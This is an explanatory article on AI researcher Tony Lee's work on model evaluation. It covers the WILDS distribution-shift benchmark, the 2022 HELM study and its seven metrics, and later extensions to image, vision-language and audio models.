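# Tony Lee and HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models

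## Tony Lee's early work: testing models on unfamiliar data, 2021–2022

Tony Lee is an AI researcher and software developer who works mainly on how to test AI models. Lee's best-known project is HELM, which came out of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and ran 30 language models through the same set of tests in 2022. Lee is listed third of fifty authors, after Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, on *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM.

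A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and other people can then adapt it to many tasks. Language models are one kind of foundation model. Before HELM, Lee worked mostly on a narrower problem called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model may be accurate on tumour slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data but inaccurate on slides from another hospital.

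### Which Tony Lee

Tony Lee is a common name, which makes his early papers hard to identify. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, has one page for every paper by a Tony Lee that nobody has yet matched to a particular person, and the topics range from railway sensors to product search at Walmart. Three of the 2021 papers on that page can safely be credited to the Lee of HELM, because they share the Stanford email name "tonyhlee" and have Liang as a co-author. Two are about a benchmark called WILDS, and the third is a study of question-answering benchmarks.

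The account "teetone" on the code-hosting site GitHub very likely belongs to Tony Lee. Its profile gives no legal name, but it shows membership of the CRFM organisation and displays the HELM and WILDS code. A profile on Exceeds AI credits a Tony Lee with building evaluation software in the HELM repository. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, also lists Lee as a co-author of a February 2023 policy brief about HELM.

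*CriticHack* (2026) cites a robotics paper, *RoboReward* (2026), with Lee as first author and Liang, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn as co-authors. Those three also worked on WILDS. MedHELM's many authors include a Tony Lee, who could be someone else. MedHELM is a medical version of HELM from 2025.

### How WILDS works

Machine learning usually rests on the assumption that test data resemble training data. In a 2021 blog post, Stanford AI Lab described the standard recipe as collecting examples, shuffling them, and assigning half to training and half to testing. A model can score very well on such a test and still fail when the data come from a different source.

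Earlier benchmarks for distribution shift often created the shift artificially, for instance by recolouring handwritten digits or by training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Such experiments are clean, but a method that handles one kind of shift may not handle another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) cited a technique that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. The paper introduced a collection of ten datasets in which the shift arises naturally, and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. Lee was the eleventh of its 23 authors.

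The team chose the datasets with specialists in the relevant fields. The split between training and test data had to reflect a real situation, and a standard model's accuracy had to drop substantially from one to the other. The training data also had to come from several sources, with each example's source recorded, so that a learning method had some chance of working out what varies between them.

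WILDS includes only datasets in which the shift causes a large loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tried Yelp reviews by different users and recognising objects in driving scenes under different weather and in different places, but left those datasets out because they found no substantial drop. WILDS therefore tests how well methods perform under harmful shifts, but does not show how often real shifts are harmful.

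Every example in WILDS has an input *x*, a correct answer *y* and a domain *d*, which records the source: a hospital, say, or a camera. Each domain has its own distribution *P_d*. The training data and the test data are both mixtures of these distributions, with different weights *q*:

P(train) = Σ q_d(train) × P_d

P(test) = Σ q_d(test) × P_d

In domain generalisation, the test domains never occur in training. For example, a model trains on photographs from some camera traps and has to recognise animals in photographs from others. In subpopulation shift, every test domain occurs in training, but the proportions change, and the goal is to minimise the highest error on any single domain. Some datasets combine the two. In one, a model trains on satellite images from before 2013, is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and has to do well in every region of the world.

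Developers tune their models on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. In datasets that test models on new domains, the validation set comes from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Most datasets also include held-out examples from the training domains, to show how well the model does on familiar data.

The drop is hard to measure because the new data may simply be more difficult. In the wheat dataset, for example, a model has to find wheat heads in photographs of fields. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from other continents. Koh and colleagues then trained a second model, replacing part of the training set with images from the test regions, and scored both models on the remaining test images. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%. The gap shrank from about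 26 points to about 14, so a large part of the original drop probably came from harder photographs.

The results below are for standard models that simply minimise their average error in training.

| Dataset | What changes | Score | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments | Group that a comment mentions | Worst-group accuracy (familiar: average) | 92.2% | 56.0% |
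| GlobalWheat | Place and time of the photograph | Average accuracy over sessions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| FMoW | Year and world region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Py150 | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

### A new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The answer is yes for half the patches, so guessing would score 50%. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. The team picked the fifth for testing because its slides looked the most different.

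Accuracy fell from 93.2% on the training hospitals to 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That is good evidence that unfamiliarity caused much of the drop. Earlier research had suggested that the main difference between hospitals was the dyes their laboratories used to stain tissue.

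Results also varied widely around this average by chance. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the standard deviation at the fifth hospital was 6.4 points. Some runs did well there, but Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them using the training and validation data. A hospital buying such a system would have the same problem, and a successful trial at one outside hospital would not solve it.

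### A minority of comments

CivilComments, a content moderation dataset, contains about 450,000 comments on news articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment as toxic or not. Classifiers trained on such data tend to treat the mere mention of some groups as a sign of toxicity. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, so a model can misclassify many of them with little effect on its average accuracy.

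Worst-group accuracy exposes this. The benchmark divides the comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) into toxic and non-toxic. This gives 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy on any of them. Without the split by toxicity, a model could be equally accurate for two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

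The standard model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% in the group where it did worst. Part of that gap arose because toxic comments are rare. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally during training raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2% but lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points.

The remaining errors were still uneven. One rebalanced model wrongly flagged about 28% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people and about 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Koh and colleagues could not rule out that people disagree more about some groups of comments, which would make those comments harder for any model.

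They also tried three training methods meant to handle distribution shift. CORAL and IRM push a model towards features that work the same way in every domain, and Group DRO concentrates training on the domain where the model is doing worst. Group DRO reached 70.0% on CivilComments, hardly better than simple rebalancing. On nearly all the other datasets, the three methods did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes did much worse.

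### Did more data help?

Labelling data is expensive. Pathologists have to mark tumours by hand, for example, while hospitals have plenty of unmarked slides. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the benchmark's ten datasets and left the labelled data and scoring rules unchanged. Lee was one of four equal first authors on the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022. Its contributions statement credits Lee with developing the experimental infrastructure and running the experiments, which numbered more than 600 and took over 7,000 hours of processor time. Lee also prepared the unlabelled tumour slides and Amazon reviews, and set up the website and leaderboards with Henrik Marklund.

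The tested methods used unlabelled data in different ways. Some trained a model so that its internal representations of the old and new domains were similar. Self-training methods used the model to predict labels for the new examples, then trained it on those predictions. Self-supervised methods first trained the model on a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

The tumour slides were the clearest success. Randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised accuracy at the fifth hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without extra data. SwAV, a self-supervised method that used unlabelled slides from that hospital, raised it to 91.4%, close to the 92.3% it achieved on familiar hospitals. A self-training method called Noisy Student reached 86.7%, but four other methods that used the same unlabelled slides scored below 82.0%.

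Results improved little on the other datasets. On satellite land-use images, the best method raised the score from 34.8% to 37.8%. No method clearly beat ordinary training on animal photographs, poverty maps, wheat, molecules or either text dataset. On CivilComments, the best method scored 66.9% on the worst-performing group, compared with 66.6% without the extra comments.

Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on DomainNet, an established test that moves from photographs to sketches, and all but one of the methods beat ordinary training there. The unlabelled images also contained useful information that the methods failed to extract. Adding the images with their true labels raised the animal-photograph score from 32.2 to 44.0.

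Lee co-wrote the section on distribution shift in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which argued that pretraining foundation models on broad unlabelled data improves their accuracy across many kinds of shift. The section also warned that pretraining may not help when a model relies on misleading correlations or when the world changes over time. Many models in the WILDS extension had been pretrained on general images or text and still did poorly on shifted data.

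Other researchers took up WILDS quickly. By July 2021, Stanford AI Lab reported that a method called Fish led the leaderboard on several datasets, and that researchers had used WILDS to study how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on shifted data. The two rise together on many tasks, so a method may raise accuracy on shifted data only because it makes the model better overall. Koh and colleagues therefore asked developers to report both. A separate study found that letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low, an obvious remedy for moderation errors, can worsen results for minority groups.

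All these scores come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do on the same data. The text baseline was DistilBERT, a small model that researchers retrained for each task, and the tumour classifier in the original paper was trained from scratch.

### Whether benchmarks agree

If results depend this much on the test, progress on one popular benchmark might not carry over to another. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), Nelson Liu, Lee, Robin Jia and Liang checked this for systems that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. They trained and tested 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks. With several settings for each approach, that came to 3,840 experiments.

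They called the agreement between two benchmarks "concurrence" and measured it as the correlation between the approaches' scores on each. One of their measures, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of approaches that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so the team's rough threshold for high concurrence, τ = 0.8, means the benchmarks agree on about 171 of them.

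Models ranked in a similar order on most benchmarks with human-written questions. SQuAD, the most popular, had a τ of 0.92 with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers, had a lower τ of 0.77 with SQuAD and 0.69 with NaturalQuestions, which is built from real search queries. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 examples to 20,000 hardly changed the ranking.

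Some artificial benchmarks did not fit this pattern. On bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated stories, approaches scored either almost perfectly or close to chance, so the scores did little to rank them. The team also built a test from passages of random words. It ranked the older approaches much as SQuAD did, but pretrained models, the biggest advance of the period, did no better on it than the older ones. A benchmark can therefore seem reliable for years and still fail to reflect a new kind of improvement.

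This is in some tension with WILDS but does not contradict it. Liu and colleagues retrained every approach on each benchmark, so they were testing whether an approach that works well on one benchmark also works well on others. WILDS tests whether a model that has already been trained still works on unfamiliar data. Even with retraining, though, an approach that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Question-answering techniques mostly kept their order across benchmarks, but FixMatch, a self-training method that did very well on DomainNet, did worse than ordinary training on the tumour slides. Researchers could not have known which would happen without running the wider set of tests.

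HELM tests toxicity detection with CivilComments, a collection of comments that is also part of WILDS. The team downloaded the comments from the data-science site Kaggle and followed the pre-processing steps in the WILDS paper. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the model is given a comment, followed by the question "Is the passage above toxic?", and must answer "True" or "False".

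## The 2022 HELM paper: why and how to measure more than accuracy

HELM covers other uses besides toxicity detection. The title page of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* lists Liang, Bommasani and Lee as lead authors and six others as major contributors. Lee also co-wrote a launch post and a policy brief that explain the project to a wider audience. All three texts are joint work, so they give the group's views and do not show which ideas were Lee's own.

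### The case for transparency

In the HELM launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee noted that language models already powered products affecting billions of people. They argued that nobody could properly weigh the benefits and risks because nobody had compared the models on a common standard.

The HELM team counted 405 datasets that people had used to test more than 40 language models. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. On average, a model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core use cases. Even when two models had results on the same dataset, one developer might have retrained its model for the test while the other had only prompted its model.

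Stanford HAI published the policy brief *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* on 28 February 2023. In slides for a talk, Bommasani, one of Lee's co-authors on the brief, complained that public debate about AI was often "untethered to actual results" and wanted policy decisions to rest on concrete evaluations.

In the launch post, an evaluation is holistic if it covers many uses and is explicit about what it leaves out, applies several metrics to each use, and tests every model under the same conditions.

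Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of datasets, so it was hard to see what they lacked. The HELM team first mapped the possible uses of a language model by task, language and type of text, including who wrote the text and when. From this map they chose 16 core use cases. Nine involve answering questions, and the others cover search, summaries, film reviews, toxic comments and miscellaneous classification. The map showed that the first version left out languages other than English, dialogue and copywriting. But the map was also incomplete. The team drew its list of tasks from the programme of one academic conference, and acknowledged that commercial users were already finding uses that researchers had never studied.

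"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" argues for several metrics because a model's faults matter where people use it. Researchers often tested for toxic output on a dataset built for that purpose, which does not show whether a model that summarises news well also writes offensive summaries. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to measure every quality on the same use case, so that trade-offs would be visible and other qualities would not be neglected in favour of accuracy.

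Equal conditions meant giving every model the same test questions and the same simple prompts. Otherwise a high score might come from a clever prompt rather than a good model.

### From an exam question to a score

HELM breaks every test into a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. A scenario is a use case, represented by a set of test inputs with reference answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives an example from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer).

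Adaptation is the procedure that makes a general-purpose model answer such questions, and HELM did this by prompting. The prompt starts by announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy and gives five solved examples. It ends with the test question, its options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model can add only one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software takes the most probable one. The correct output is "D".

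A metric turns the outputs into a number. The obvious one here is exact match, which gives 1 for "D" and 0 for anything else, then averages over all the questions. The paper illustrates the next step with one model's scores: 0.571 on the original questions, 0.551 when the wording contains small errors, and 0.524 when the team changes the dialect or the people mentioned.

The five solved examples stay the same for every test question in a run. Someone adapting a model might have only a handful of examples, so the team considered this more realistic than picking new ones for each question. They repeated each test with three different sets of examples to see how much the choice affected the results.

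### The seven metrics

The team collected more than 30 desirable qualities from AI conferences' calls for papers. They kept those they could measure by giving a model some text and reading its output and probabilities, without knowing how the model worked or who would use it. That ruled out privacy, explainability and security, among others. The remaining seven were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

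**Accuracy** is the standard score for each task. For multiple-choice questions it is exact match, and for summaries it is the overlap in wording with a human-written summary.

**Calibration** measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence here is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. The team sorted answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

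ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and matches it in the second, so with these two groups the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. A lower ECE is better.

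This model's confidence would also be useless for deciding which answers a person should check, because the model is right equally often in both groups. ECE does not directly measure how useful confidence is for this purpose, so the team also calculated a model's accuracy on the 10% of answers in which it was most confident.

**Robustness** measures whether a model copes with harmless changes such as misspellings or different capitalisation. The software makes several altered versions of each input, and only the worst result counts:

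Robustness = average over inputs of (lowest score among the altered versions)

This is strict, since a model that answers two of the three versions of every question correctly scores 0. The test is still much narrower than WILDS, because measuring real distribution shift requires information about the training data, which most developers had not released.

**Fairness** uses the same calculation with different changes to the text. The software rewrites Standard American English with features of African American English, or swaps words that indicate race or gender. This works on almost any dataset, but it starts from one group's text and may miss other differences in how people write. For datasets that already label groups, such as CivilComments, the team also compared accuracy between those groups.

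**Bias** concerns what a model writes, whether or not its answers are correct. If its text contains five male words and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. The score is each share's distance from an even split, here 0.214, and an even split would score 0. A similar calculation checks whether the model links occupations such as "mathematician" to one gender more than the other. An even split is a debatable target, since some source texts are mainly about one gender.

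**Toxicity** is the share of generated texts that Perspective API, an automated detector, flags as toxic. In the paper's worked example, the detector flags one of three completions. The flagged words, "son of an immigrant grocer", are hardly offensive. The team knew the detector made mistakes but preferred it to newer ones because researchers had studied its faults in detail.

**Efficiency** covers the energy and emissions of training and the time a model takes to answer. When developers had not published their energy use, the team estimated it:

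Energy = number of chips × average power per chip × training time × 1.1

The factor of 1.1 allows for cooling and other overheads. Response times are harder to compare because heavy traffic can slow a commercial service. The team therefore estimated each model's speed without such delays and, where the model's design was public, its speed on standard hardware.

Seven metrics and 16 scenarios make 112 pairs, and the team measured 98 of them (87.5%). Eight of the missing pairs are bias and toxicity on four multiple-choice tests, where the model writes no text to check. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on two summarisation datasets. The team left these out partly because it worried that altering a long article might also change what a good summary should contain.

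### What the tests found in 2022

The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. It used about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 of access to commercial models and 19,500 hours of processor time. Besides the core scenarios, the team ran 26 narrower ones on particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation. Coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% to 96.0%. Most of the remaining gaps arose because some models did not supply usable probabilities. The results are for 2022 models and are of little use for judging current ones.

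OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons across the core scenarios. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came second. Anthropic's model, which had only 52 billion parameters, came third. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models further on human feedback, and the HELM team concluded that this was an efficient way to improve accuracy. But that conclusion rests on a few finished products, and the companies had not disclosed exactly how they trained them, so other differences between the models may have contributed to their accuracy.

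Accuracy, robustness and fairness generally rose and fell together, partly because HELM's robustness and fairness scores are themselves accuracy scores on altered inputs. The team made a similar point. But there were large exceptions, which a ranking by ordinary accuracy would have hidden. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model, with 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the team altered the inputs.

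The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by task. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a test of basic science, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models that scored higher on fairness also tended to mention men and women less evenly.

Most models were poor at toxicity detection. Meta's OPT, one of the more accurate models overall, scored 50.1% on CivilComments, about what guessing would achieve. When only the model's worst result across altered versions of each comment counted, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mentioned White people. The low figures are less surprising because a model that is close to guessing will often change its answer when the wording changes, but the difference between the groups is harder to explain.

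Higher accuracy came with a different problem on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of all the questions correctly, far ahead of T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). On the ambiguous questions, these three models' errors leaned towards common social stereotypes, while all the other models' errors leaned the opposite way. Three models are weak evidence that accuracy and stereotyping generally rise together, but they are a good reason to measure both.

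The team also found a flaw in HELM's accuracy scores for summarization, which measured how closely a model's summary resembled a reference summary from a news dataset. People rated the language models' summaries above the references, so a model could lose points for writing a better summary than the reference.

### How equal were the conditions?

The team's own experiments complicate its claim to have tested all models on equal terms. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible ending for a passage. OPT scored 79.1% when each ending appeared in a separate prompt and the software chose the one to which OPT assigned the highest probability. When all the endings appeared together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, which is close to guessing.

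The exam-style prompt also contained five solved examples, while the separate prompts contained none, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the format. They do show that one model can look excellent or almost useless on the same questions, depending on the prompt. The best format varied from model to model.

The choice of solved examples could also affect scores. On one version of NaturalQuestions, an older OpenAI model called davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. But for 24 of the 28 models in that comparison, the gap between the best and worst sets was typically below 0.03. Going from no examples to one improved nearly every result, but adding more helped inconsistently.

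*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges that this is a fundamental problem for fair comparison. It says that a model that scored poorly might do well under other conditions. T0++, for instance, was tested with five examples, although its developers had designed it to work with none. The paper recommends that developers state how others should test their models.

Bommasani and colleagues still defended using the same prompts for every model. They argued that users will not know the wording that suits a model best, so a good model should respond well to plain requests. They also argued that if every developer chose its own prompt, nobody could tell how much of a score came from the model and how much from the prompt.

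That is a sound reason for standardising, but the resulting rankings show only which models did best with HELM's prompts. A company choosing a model for one task may care more about which would do best after each developer had tuned its own prompts.

### Perplexity and accuracy

Running thousands of tests would be unnecessary if one number predicted the results. An obvious candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. Pretraining loss expresses the same thing on a logarithmic scale. Models split text into tokens differently, so the HELM team used bits per byte, a related measure that allows a fairer comparison.

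How well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its accuracy when comparing models from different developers. The five models that were best at predicting text included GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and OPT, but not text-davinci-002, the most accurate model on the core scenarios. Some developers had trained their models on The Pile, the collection of text that the team used for this comparison, which may have given those models an advantage. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same five models also did best on tweets and on samples of English from ten countries. Further training on human feedback may have made text-davinci-002 better at answering questions without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

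The question returned in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He also suggested limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

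Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, was more doubtful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Kaplan also stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) pointed to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

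HELM's finding does not refute Pachocki's proposal. The HELM team compared finished models from 12 organisations, while Pachocki tracked successive models at one company. HELM too found steady progress within a family of models, with larger versions reliably more accurate. Its finding bears more on comparisons between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reported in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had already named these comparisons as a difficulty. They supported perplexity limits as one measure among several, but warned that developers could game them. For instance, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

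Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress could continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the same would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

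## Extending the tests to images, audio and robots, 2023–2026

HELM is software as well as a study. Stanford CRFM published the code, and anyone can add data, models or scoring rules to it without rebuilding the rest. From 2023, Lee and other researchers used it to test models that generate images, models that answer questions about images or sound, and models that score videos of robots.

### Running a test

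Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software's documentation, includes a three-command example that tests GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on philosophy questions from MMLU.

The first command, `helm-run`, runs the test. The user names the scenario and the model by typing `mmlu:subject=philosophy,model=openai/gpt2`, limits the test to ten questions and chooses a name for the set of results. The software expands this into a full run specification by adding what the user left out, such as the prompt's wording, the number of solved examples and the metrics. It then loads the questions, builds a prompt for each, sends the prompts to the model and scores the answers against the reference answers. It saves the prompts, answers and scores.

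The second command, `helm-summarize`, combines the saved scores into tables. The third, `helm-server`, starts a website on the user's computer that shows the tables and every prompt with the model's response. The software connects to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers through a single interface, so users can repeat the test on another model by changing only the model name in the first command. Stanford CRFM lists ten papers that used the software to evaluate models, including one on reading tables and one on medical tasks.

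Yifan Mai, rather than Lee, was the lead maintainer of the HELM software. The contributions statement in the 2023 paper on image generation credits Mai with the evaluation infrastructure. It credits Lee with co-leading the project, helping to design its framework, writing the code for scenarios, metrics and models, and running experiments. *RoboReward*, Lee's 2026 robotics paper, thanks Mai for maintaining the HELM code. So from at least 2023, Lee mostly built new tests on software that Mai maintained.

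### Three new benchmarks

Lee was first author of three papers that extended HELM to other kinds of model. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues introduced HEIM, which tests models that generate images from written descriptions, in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023). *VHELM* (2024) covers vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. *AHELM* (2025) covers models that take audio.

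| Benchmark | Models tested | Aspects | Test data | Who or what scored open-ended outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIM | 26 | 12 | 62 scenarios | Crowdworkers and software |
| VHELM | 22 | 9 | 21 existing datasets | Prometheus-Vision, a vision-language model |
| AHELM | 14, plus 3 simpler systems | 10 | 14 existing datasets and 2 new ones | GPT-4o, a language model |

All three benchmarks score "aspects", which are qualities such as reasoning, bias or safety. In 2022, the original HELM team tried to measure every metric on the same use cases, but the newer benchmarks mostly assign each dataset to an aspect. In VHELM, for example, the bias score comes from a single dataset about bias, so it does not show whether a model that captions photographs well also stereotypes the people in them.

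### Drawing pictures

Earlier tests of image generators mainly checked whether a picture matched its description and looked realistic. HEIM also covers aspects including originality, reasoning (whether the picture has the right number of objects in the right places), toxicity and languages other than English. Lee and colleagues found existing results for only 11% of the combinations of model and aspect.

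In the human evaluation, at least five crowdworkers rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the description, how much it looked like a real photograph, and how pleasing and original it was. They also said whether its subject was clear. Software checked for nudity and watermarks, counted objects, and estimated the gender and skin tone of the people shown. To measure fairness, robustness and multilingual ability, the team altered or translated the descriptions and recorded how much less closely the pictures matched them.

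The models in HEIM and VHELM are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was the best at matching descriptions, winning 97% of its comparisons with other models, but it won only 10% on gender bias. The small open model minDALL-E won 15% on matching descriptions and 100% on gender bias. The second score doesn't establish that minDALL-E is fair, because software classified the gender of the people in its pictures, and a model that draws people badly could score well if the classifications happened to split evenly between men and women.

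DALL-E 2 also had weaknesses. It scored only 47.2% on a test of drawing the right objects in the right numbers and positions. Its average rating for matching the description was 4.44 in English, but fell by 0.16 in Spanish, 0.54 in Chinese and 2.64 in Hindi. No model scored above 3 for realism, while real photographs averaged 4.48.

Crowdworkers' scores for the pictures often differed from automated scores. The correlation was 0.42 for matching the description, 0.59 for realism and 0.39 for beauty, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Automated scores for beauty were higher for models that developers had trained further on art and high-quality images. The crowdworkers preferred Promptist, which rewrites the description before drawing the picture.

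Lee and colleagues concluded that image tests need human ratings, but they saw limits in those ratings. Crowdworkers can disagree considerably about beauty and originality, and artists or lawyers might judge differently from them. The bias scores covered only skin tone and two genders. Some of Lee's co-authors worked at Adobe and Aleph Alpha, which had each made one of the tested models, but the team stated that it had treated all models equally.

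### Answering questions about images

To make testing cheap and fast, the VHELM team dropped the human ratings that HEIM had used. VHELM scores text, which is easier to check than a picture. The team turned as many questions as possible into multiple choice, so that software could compare the model's answer with the correct letter.

The *VHELM* team used Prometheus-Vision, itself a vision-language model, to score captions and other free-form answers. The model compared each answer with a reference and rated it from 1 to 5. Earlier research had found that its scores correlated with people's, but the team acknowledged that the scores were still imperfect.

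The team finished testing on 17 September 2024, using up to 1,000 examples per scenario and no solved examples in the prompts. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o came first, winning 79% of its comparisons with other models. It did less well on bias and on recognising hateful memes.

The bias test shows an image of a person and asks, for example, whether the person is a dentist or a dental hygienist. The right answer is "unclear". Claude 3 Opus answered correctly 58.7% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, the faster and cheaper version, 8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.4% and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash 74.0%. The gaps between larger and smaller versions were narrower on the other aspects, so a customer comparing only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

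No model did well at recognising hateful memes, and the best score on this yes-or-no task was 62.2%. Translating questions also lowered scores, to an average of 64.8% in Spanish and 57.0% in Swahili. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.9% on sketches and unusual images, behind Gemini 1.5 Flash at 88.6%, even though GPT-4o was ahead on most other tests. Lee had studied a related problem in WILDS, which tests how well models handle data that differs from their training data.

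Models that anyone could download did much worse than commercial ones. The team read the answers and attributed part of the gap to these models often writing long sentences when the prompt asked for a single letter. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, which matters to users but is different from failing to understand the image.

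VHELM's safety results are harder to interpret. The test hides harmful requests in images, and nearly every model scored close to perfect. But the score was based on the share of replies that Perspective API, the detector from the 2022 paper, flagged as toxic, so a polite, detailed guide to committing fraud might pass. The team admitted that its coverage of safety and toxicity was thin, and warned that good fairness scores might only mean that existing datasets do not truly test fairness. It also expected that developers could game the benchmark, and hoped to add questions that no model could have seen in training.

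### Listening to audio

AHELM tested 14 models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud between February and June 2025. The team collected existing datasets and made two new ones with computer-generated speech.

PARADE tests for stereotypes. The model hears a voice say something that people in two roles are equally likely to say, such as "I need to backspace that error." It must choose whether the speaker is more likely a programmer or a typist, or answer "unclear", which is correct. Each line has a male and a female version, so a model that changes its answer with the voice is relying on gender. The dataset covers 20 pairs of occupations and five pairs of social statuses, such as rich and poor. *AHELM* gives its size as 938 examples in one place and 436 in another.

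CoRe-Bench tests reasoning about long spoken conversations. The team chose the speakers' backgrounds and relationship, had language models write the dialogue, checked automatically that each question had an answer, and turned the text into speech. A typical question asks for the first speaker's favourite kind of music, which the model has to infer from the conversation. The benchmark also includes some questions that the conversation doesn't answer, to catch models that guess.

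Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and led on five of the ten aspects. For comparison, the team also tested three simple systems, in each of which one program turned speech into text and GPT-4o answered from the transcript. GPT-4o therefore had no access to tone of voice or background noise. Yet the best of these systems came sixth out of 17 and beat nine of the 14 audio models.

One reason is that dedicated transcription software handles noise well. The three systems came second, third and fifth on robustness. Another is that some of the tests hardly required listening. The transcript systems did best of all on MELD, in which a model names the emotion in a line from the television series *Friends*. The words alone often reveal the emotion. On MUStARD, which tests for sarcasm, the same systems ranked in the lower half, because sarcasm depends more on delivery and on how people interact.

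A high score on MELD is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize emotion from the sound of a voice. Comparing audio models with transcript systems takes few resources, and it exposed a flaw that a ranking of audio models alone would have missed. It also suggests that a company that only needs to process speech may not need an audio model. As expected, the transcript systems did poorly at identifying music.

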